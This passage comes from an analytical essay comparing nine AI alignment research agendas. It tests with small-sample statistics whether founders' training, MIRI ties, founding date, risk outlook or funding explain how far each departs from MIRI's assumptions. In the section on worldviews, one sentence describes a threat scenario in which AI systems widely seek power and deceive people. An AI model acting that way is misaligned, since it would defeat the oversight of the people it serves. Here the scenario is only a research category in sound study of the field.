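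Murfet's career partly fits the pattern. He had been an academic mathematician for years and brought algebraic geometry with him. But he had a university post, so he left for a different reason than Wundt did. Byrnes fits less well because he didn't build his agenda on physics. He worked largely outside universities, so he may have had little need to protect his standing as a physicist.

The theory is based on one discipline in a few countries, and Ben-David and Collins chose psychology partly because it had succeeded. Other people may have combined two fields for the same reasons without establishing a lasting discipline.

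None of the four studies addresses whether a newcomer will reject the assumptions of the people already working on a problem. For example, an economist who brought expected utility into alignment would be an outsider borrowing from their home field, but would agree with MIRI about how to describe an agent's aims. High and low departure scores are therefore each compatible with a large or a small pivot.

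### Surveys of alignment researchers

A survey could fill the gap in these studies by asking alignment researchers what they studied. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them in 2024. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that most respondents were under 30 and that about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. They also describe the respondents' gender, politics and career stage, but not their field of study. They released the anonymised answers and a tool for analysing them.

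More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although respondents had expected the community to be lukewarm about this. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how many colleagues would choose high intelligence as the most important quality in an effective researcher. The community apparently values intelligence less, and hard work and collaboration more, than its members assume. That is closer to the French organiser's view than to Wentworth's, though the survey collected opinions and didn't measure who had been effective.

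The sample is a poor guide to founders. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, which favours people who entered the field through rationalist forums. About 18% of respondents, roughly 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but someone can run a training programme or a testing group without having started a theory. The employers respondents chose to name include OpenAI, Anthropic and Astera, but not MIRI, the Alignment Research Center, Timaeus or Mila. Respondents were also less excited about theoretical approaches than about testing models or examining their internal workings, so founders of theoretical agendas are a minority in the field the survey describes.

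No published dataset appears to record the disciplines of people who founded alignment agendas. Testing whether physicists do better would also require data on founders from every field, including physics, whose agendas never got far enough to appear in a review.

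## Whether training predicts ancestors and departures

The table below compares the nine codings. A partial match means that a founder's field supplied one of the agenda's outside ancestors but not the main one.

| Agenda | Year | Formal training | Route of entry | Main outside ancestor | Match | Departure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Unconfirmed | MIRI | Imprecise probability | Unknown | 1 |
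| Finite factored sets | 2021 | Pure mathematics | MIRI | Pearl's work on causality | Partial | 0 |
| Natural abstractions | 2021 | Unconfirmed | Rationalist forums | Information theory and chaos theory | Unknown | 2 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 2022 | Physics | Rationalist forums | Neuroscience | No | 4 |
| Shard theory | 2022 | Computer science | Rationalist forums | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 4 |
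| Heuristic arguments | 2022 | Theoretical computer science | MIRI, university and AI laboratory | Number theory | Partial | 1 |
| Singular learning theory | 2023 | Pure mathematics; physics | Mainly university | Watanabe's theory, built on algebraic geometry | Yes | 4 |
| Computational mechanics | 2024 | Physics; neuroscience | University | Computational mechanics | Yes | 3 |
| Scientist AI | 2025 | Computer science | University | Generative flow networks | Yes | 4 |

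All nine agendas can be included in a test of routes, but only seven can be included in a test of formal training, because the degrees of the other two agendas' founders remain unconfirmed.

### How often founders borrowed from their own field

Under the coding rule, an agenda matches if any founder's training fits any of its outside ancestors. Six of the seven agendas match, all except brain-like AGI safety. If only the main ancestor counts, finite factored sets and heuristic arguments no longer match, which leaves four. If a founder must also have learned the borrowed theory while studying for a degree, only two remain, because Murfet (singular learning theory) and Bengio (Scientist AI) came to their theories long after their doctorates.

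That leaves shard theory and computational mechanics. Shard theory is a doubtful case because Turner had redirected his doctorate towards AI safety, so his interest in alignment helped determine what he studied. Only Riechers learned his agenda's main ancestor as a student before he had any involvement in alignment.

Even the generous count of six is less impressive than it looks, because the fields are broad and most agendas borrow from more than one. Some matches would turn up by luck. To estimate how many, one can sort the borrowings roughly as follows:

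- mathematics and computer science: finite factored sets, heuristic arguments
- neuroscience and computer science: brain-like AGI safety, shard theory
- mathematics and physics: singular learning theory
- physics: computational mechanics
- computer science: Scientist AI

If the founders' degrees were assigned to the seven agendas at random, with each team's degrees kept together, a computer science degree would match five agendas, Garrabrant's mathematics degree three, and Byrnes's physics degree two. The teams behind singular learning theory and computational mechanics each have degrees in two fields, and each would match four agendas. A random assignment gives four matches on average, and 648 of the 5,040 possible assignments (about 13%) give six or more.

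Founders may well borrow from their own field more often than chance would predict, but seven cases are too few to establish this. The sorting of work into fields is also debatable. Counting Pearl's work as statistics, for example, would slightly lower the number of matches expected by chance.

### Starting from a tool or from a question

In each of the mismatches, the founder started with a question and took the main ancestor from whichever field had worked on it. Byrnes started with how a brain-like system comes to want things, Garrabrant with time, and Christiano with reasoning weaker than proof.

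Riechers, Murfet and Bengio, by contrast, each started with a theory, a branch of mathematics or a method they already had, and found a use for it in alignment. Their agendas match their training, which is unsurprising because people who start with a tool usually start with one they know.

Kosoy's and Wentworth's agendas look more like Byrnes's, although their degrees are unconfirmed, because they also learned much of what they needed while developing their agendas. Such founders' knowledge of a field is partly a result of the agenda, so a biography written afterwards would make their training seem to match the agenda better than it did. Counting only degrees completed before the founding text avoids most of this problem, though not in Turner's case. Shard theory is also hard to place because it began with Pope's question, but the answer came from a field Turner already knew.

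Whether a founder began with a tool or a question therefore seems to predict a match better than the founder's degree does. But this idea came from looking at these cases, so the same cases can't test it. Established academics who turn to alignment already have a tool to bring, and the three agendas that began with a tool all came mainly from universities. They are also the three most recent, so the distinction between tool and question overlaps with both route and date.

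### Departure scores by degree and by commitment

Among these agendas, founders' training does not predict how far they depart from MIRI. Two agendas from the same field differ by 2.2 points on average, and two from different fields by 1.7. The two from mathematics score 0 and 4, the two from physics 4 and 3, and the three from computer science 1, 4 and 4.

This result depends heavily on how singular learning theory is classified. It counts here as mathematics because Murfet established the agenda and knew the geometry, but two of its four founders trained in physics. If it counts as physics instead, the averages become 1.3 points within a field and 2.0 between fields, as one would expect if training mattered. Physics would then have high scores of 4, 4 and 3. These scores could mean that physicists depart further from MIRI than other people do, but two other facts could each explain them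 just as well: none of these physicists had worked with MIRI, and none published a founding text before 2022.

The total also hides large differences between the five commitments:

| Commitment | Points, all agendas | Agendas that revise or drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The object of study is an idealised agent | 7 | All except finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism |
| A utility function describes its aims | 4 | Brain-like AGI safety, shard theory, Scientist AI |
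| A probability distribution describes its beliefs | 1 | Infra-Bayesianism |
| The theorist can set training aside | 8 | Brain-like AGI safety, shard theory, singular learning theory, computational mechanics, Scientist AI |
| Theory comes before experiment | 3 | Natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics |

The commitment about training varies most. Four agendas keep it, three drop it and two revise it. The four that keep it also have the four lowest scores, so dividing the agendas into low and high scores also divides them by whether the founders brought training into the theory. This is a problem because the commitment is the least secure of the five. Without it, finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism and heuristic arguments would score 0 or 1 and all the others 2 or 3. The order would stay the same, but the gap between the low and high scores would shrink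 to as little as one point.

The agendas differ least in how they treat probability. Founders from physics, mathematics and computer science all kept the standard treatment, some only because they had no reason to discuss it. The one agenda that revises it came from MIRI's own circle, where people had spent years on the problems of a reasoner that is smaller than the world it reasons about. Close ties to a programme can evidently give people better reasons to change it, as well as reasons to keep it.

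### What an exact test can show

Patterns in nine cases can easily look stronger than they are. Suppose the founders of four of the nine agendas had come through MIRI, and those agendas had the four lowest scores. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of this result if the route made no difference. There are 126 ways to pick four agendas out of nine, and only one picks the four lowest, so the probability is 1/126, or about 0.008. Researchers often take results below 0.05 seriously.

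Suppose one agenda from each group changes places, so that MIRI's group has three of the four lowest scores. There are four ways to choose the three low agendas and five ways to choose the high one, which makes 20 combinations. The test counts every result at least as strong as the observed one, so the perfect split brings the total to 21. The probability rises to 21/126, or about 0.17, so a single swap turns a striking result into one that chance would produce about one time in six.

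The real table does have four agendas with scores of 2 or less. What it doesn't have is an obvious list of founders who came through MIRI. The answer depends on where one draws the line:

| Agendas counted as coming through MIRI | Low scores in that group | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism, whose founders had posts at MIRI or its support | 2 of 2 | 6/36, about 0.17 |
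| These two and heuristic arguments, since Christiano wrote papers with MIRI researchers | 3 of 3 | 4/84, about 0.05 |
| These three and natural abstractions | 4 of 4 | 1/126, about 0.008 |
| These four, brain-like AGI safety and shard theory, to include everyone from the forums | 4 of 6 | 10/84, about 0.12 |
| The same six without heuristic arguments, if Christiano counts as an academic | 3 of 5 | 45/126, about 0.36 |

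The figure of 0.008 is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on counting Wentworth as part of MIRI's circle while leaving out Byrnes and Turner, who published on the same forums. The only apparent reason for this grouping is that it separates the low scores from the high ones.

Grouping the agendas by documented work with MIRI is easier to defend, because one can check that work without knowing the scores. This grouping gives a probability of about 0.05. If "low" means a score of 1 or less, the probability is 1/84, or about 0.012, since the three agendas in the MIRI group are then the only low ones. But if infra-Bayesianism is excluded as part of Kosoy's older agenda, the original cutoff gives 3/28, or about 0.11. One could take these probabilities at face value only if someone had fixed the groups and the cutoff before seeing the scores, and nobody did that here.

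The test also wrongly treats the nine agendas as independent. Gietelink Oldenziel contributed to two of them, Turner and Pope borrowed from Byrnes, and the founders closest to MIRI knew one another's work. The nine agendas therefore provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones would.

Formal training is no better a predictor on the same test. The three agendas from pure mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists include the only two low scores among the seven with confirmed degrees, even though people trained to prove theorems might be expected to be comfortable with MIRI's methods. Chance would produce that result with a probability of 5/35, or about 0.14. Even if Byrnes's and Riechers's agendas had been the two highest of the seven, that would have been weak evidence for an effect of physics, since the probability by chance would have been 1/21, or just under 0.05. A sample this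 small can't establish or rule out such an effect.

### Date and work with MIRI

The most serious rival to MIRI as an explanation is the calendar. All three agendas from before 2022 have low scores, and five of the six later ones have high scores. The probability of this by luck is 4/84, exactly the same as for documented work with MIRI. The two explanations are hard to separate because they agree about seven of the nine agendas:

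| | Founding text before 2022 | Founding text in 2022 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Founder had worked with MIRI | Finite factored sets (0), infra-Bayesianism (1) | Heuristic arguments (1) |
| Founder had not worked with MIRI | Natural abstractions (2) | Brain-like AGI safety (4), shard theory (4), singular learning theory (4), computational mechanics (3), Scientist AI (4) |

The choice between the explanations therefore depends on the two agendas where they disagree. Heuristic arguments came late but stayed close to MIRI, which suggests that an agenda's date doesn't fully explain how close it stays. Working at MIRI doesn't seem to fully explain it either, since natural abstractions stayed fairly close although Wentworth held no post there. His ties to the rationalist community might explain his score, but Byrnes and Turner had similar ties and scored 4.

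The date explanation is also vague about what changed. Two of the highest scores belong to Byrnes and to Pope and Turner, who based their founding texts mostly on reasoning about brains and reinforcement learning, not on experiments with large language models. This counts against the obvious candidate, that such models became the main thing to study. If the dividing line moves to the end of 2022, after which founders turned mainly to trained networks or ways of training them, the probability rises to 10/84, or about 0.12. A broader interest in how systems learn fits the dates better than language models do, but that explanation is close to restating what the scores measure.

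### Who chose MIRI, and why

MIRI may also have attracted people who already agreed with it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) rates most agendas by how difficult a version of the alignment problem they target, though the annual reviews of AI safety research don't sort agendas by what their founders studied. In its worst case, AI systems widely seek power and may deceive people the first time they try. In its optimistic case, the dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment.

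The reviewers gave a worst-case rating to natural abstractions (departure score 2), heuristic arguments (1), Byrnes's work (4) and the learning-theoretic agenda (1), which includes infra-Bayesianism. They rated singular learning theory (4) and computational mechanics (3) as pessimistic, one step below the worst case, and shard theory (4) as optimistic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) adds a pessimistic rating for Scientist AI (4). Finite factored sets has no rating. Among the eight rated agendas, the three with scores below 3 are all in the worst-case group, which would happen by chance with a probability of 5/70, or about 0.07.

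A prior belief about the danger could plausibly explain the low scores. Someone who expects a capable system to hide its aims will put little trust in tests on present models, and has a reason both to work with MIRI and to keep its style of theory. If so, MIRI had less influence than it appears to have had. Byrnes is the exception, since he also targets the worst case but makes training central.

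The ratings are weak evidence. The reviewers call them best guesses, spent about an hour on each entry, and made them years after most of the founding texts. Working on a pessimistic theory might also make a founder more pessimistic. Testing that would require a record of people's views before and after they joined MIRI. For the forums, Turner's case is the closest to such a record. He moved from 0 to 4 while staying in the same field and community, so neither can explain the change.

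The 2024 review lists MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive, describes MIRI as a governance organisation, and notes that some of the former researchers still work on alignment elsewhere. This is the start of a natural experiment. If those researchers move away from the commitments of agent foundations in their new posts, that would suggest that working at MIRI had kept them committed. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because people can keep habits they learned at work as well as beliefs they brought to it.

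### Whether the money explains it

Funders could have shaped the agendas by paying for some kinds of theory and not others. Publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, as collected in the 2024 review, was $1.7 million for the Alignment Research Center's theory work (departure score 1), about $700,000 for Timaeus (4), more than $580,000 for the successors of shard theory (4), $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda (1) and $74,000 for Simplex (3). Of the two agendas that stayed closest to MIRI, the Alignment Research Center's received the most funding of the five and the learning-theoretic agenda received the second least.

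The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported work at both ends of the scale, giving money to the Alignment Research Center, Timaeus, Kosoy's agenda and Simplex. It doesn't seem to have required any particular attitude to agent foundations.

These sums are a poor measure of what founders were thinking when they began, because most of the grants came after the founding texts and private money isn't included. Labels can also mislead: the review counts the British research agency ARIA among the funders of Kosoy's agenda, but according to a note, ARIA pays her for related work on AI systems with guaranteed safety properties. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety stopped collecting public funding figures in 2025, so nobody can use the later edition to extend the comparison.

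Funders' preferences may matter more for future agendas than for existing ones. Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and starred its favourites, including jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, the latter of which it introduced by discussing language models. A founder who needs a grant has some reason to work on a starred area. But eight of the nine founding texts appeared before 2025, so this call can't explain their founders' choices.

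Money could still have produced the pattern indirectly, by affecting which agendas lasted. Suppose ten people start theories of ideal agents, five with a salary from MIRI and five without. Four of the salaried founders continue long enough for others to notice their work, but only one of the unsalaried founders does. Four of the five surviving founders would then be from MIRI, even though MIRI had no effect on what anyone believed.

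### Agendas that left the record

Agendas disappear often enough to make this a real concern. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* reported in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since its author entered the field, unless one described them very broadly. He guessed that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. The review's list of dead or absorbed projects includes logical induction and quantilisers, both of which Demski and Garrabrant had discussed in "Embedded Agency".

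That review included an agenda only if someone had worked on it recently and the author had heard of it. The 2024 edition left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. This comparison has the same bias because it requires a founding text. Both would omit someone who spent two years trying to apply topology to alignment and gave up without writing a programme.

Reviews can miss even a known agenda. The 2024 review left out Byrnes, who had been in the 2023 one, until he pointed this out in a comment. The reviewers estimated that his agenda had one full-time researcher. The other agendas are not much larger. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that the learning-theoretic agenda had three people, and that natural abstractions, heuristic explanations and Scientist AI had between one and ten each. A programme this small may end if a founder changes jobs.

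Finite factored sets has no entry of its own in the 2024 review, and the 2025 edition lists a later paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on factored space models under natural abstractions. Shard theory appears in the 2024 review only through its "descendents", with a note that the work had become more of an experimental machine learning agenda. Someone who compared the agendas as they stood at the end of 2024, rather than by their founding texts, would therefore have had no separate entry for finite factored sets, which scored 0, and would probably have scored shard theory above 4.

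Missing cases also affect the count of matches. Murfet and Riechers both dismissed the use of their theories for alignment at first, and other specialists may have done the same and never returned to it. The count therefore shows that specialists who succeeded often brought their home field into alignment, but not how likely a specialist is to do so.

The company Conjecture deliberately tried to produce new agendas through Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research whose first cohort ran in late 2022. Refine aimed to increase the variety of approaches, on the view that the available mentors steered newcomers into a few existing ones. The organiser announced in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that no further cohorts were planned for the foreseeable future. Meeting the original aim would have taken more effort, and MATS was already doing well at expanding conceptual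 research.

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote for the Refine programme before he co-founded the singular learning theory agenda. Alignment Forum's *Refine* page, which collects posts from the programme, includes his "All the posts I will never write". Following up everyone who entered a programme like this would be a better test than any list of established agendas, because it would include the people who tried to found an agenda and failed.
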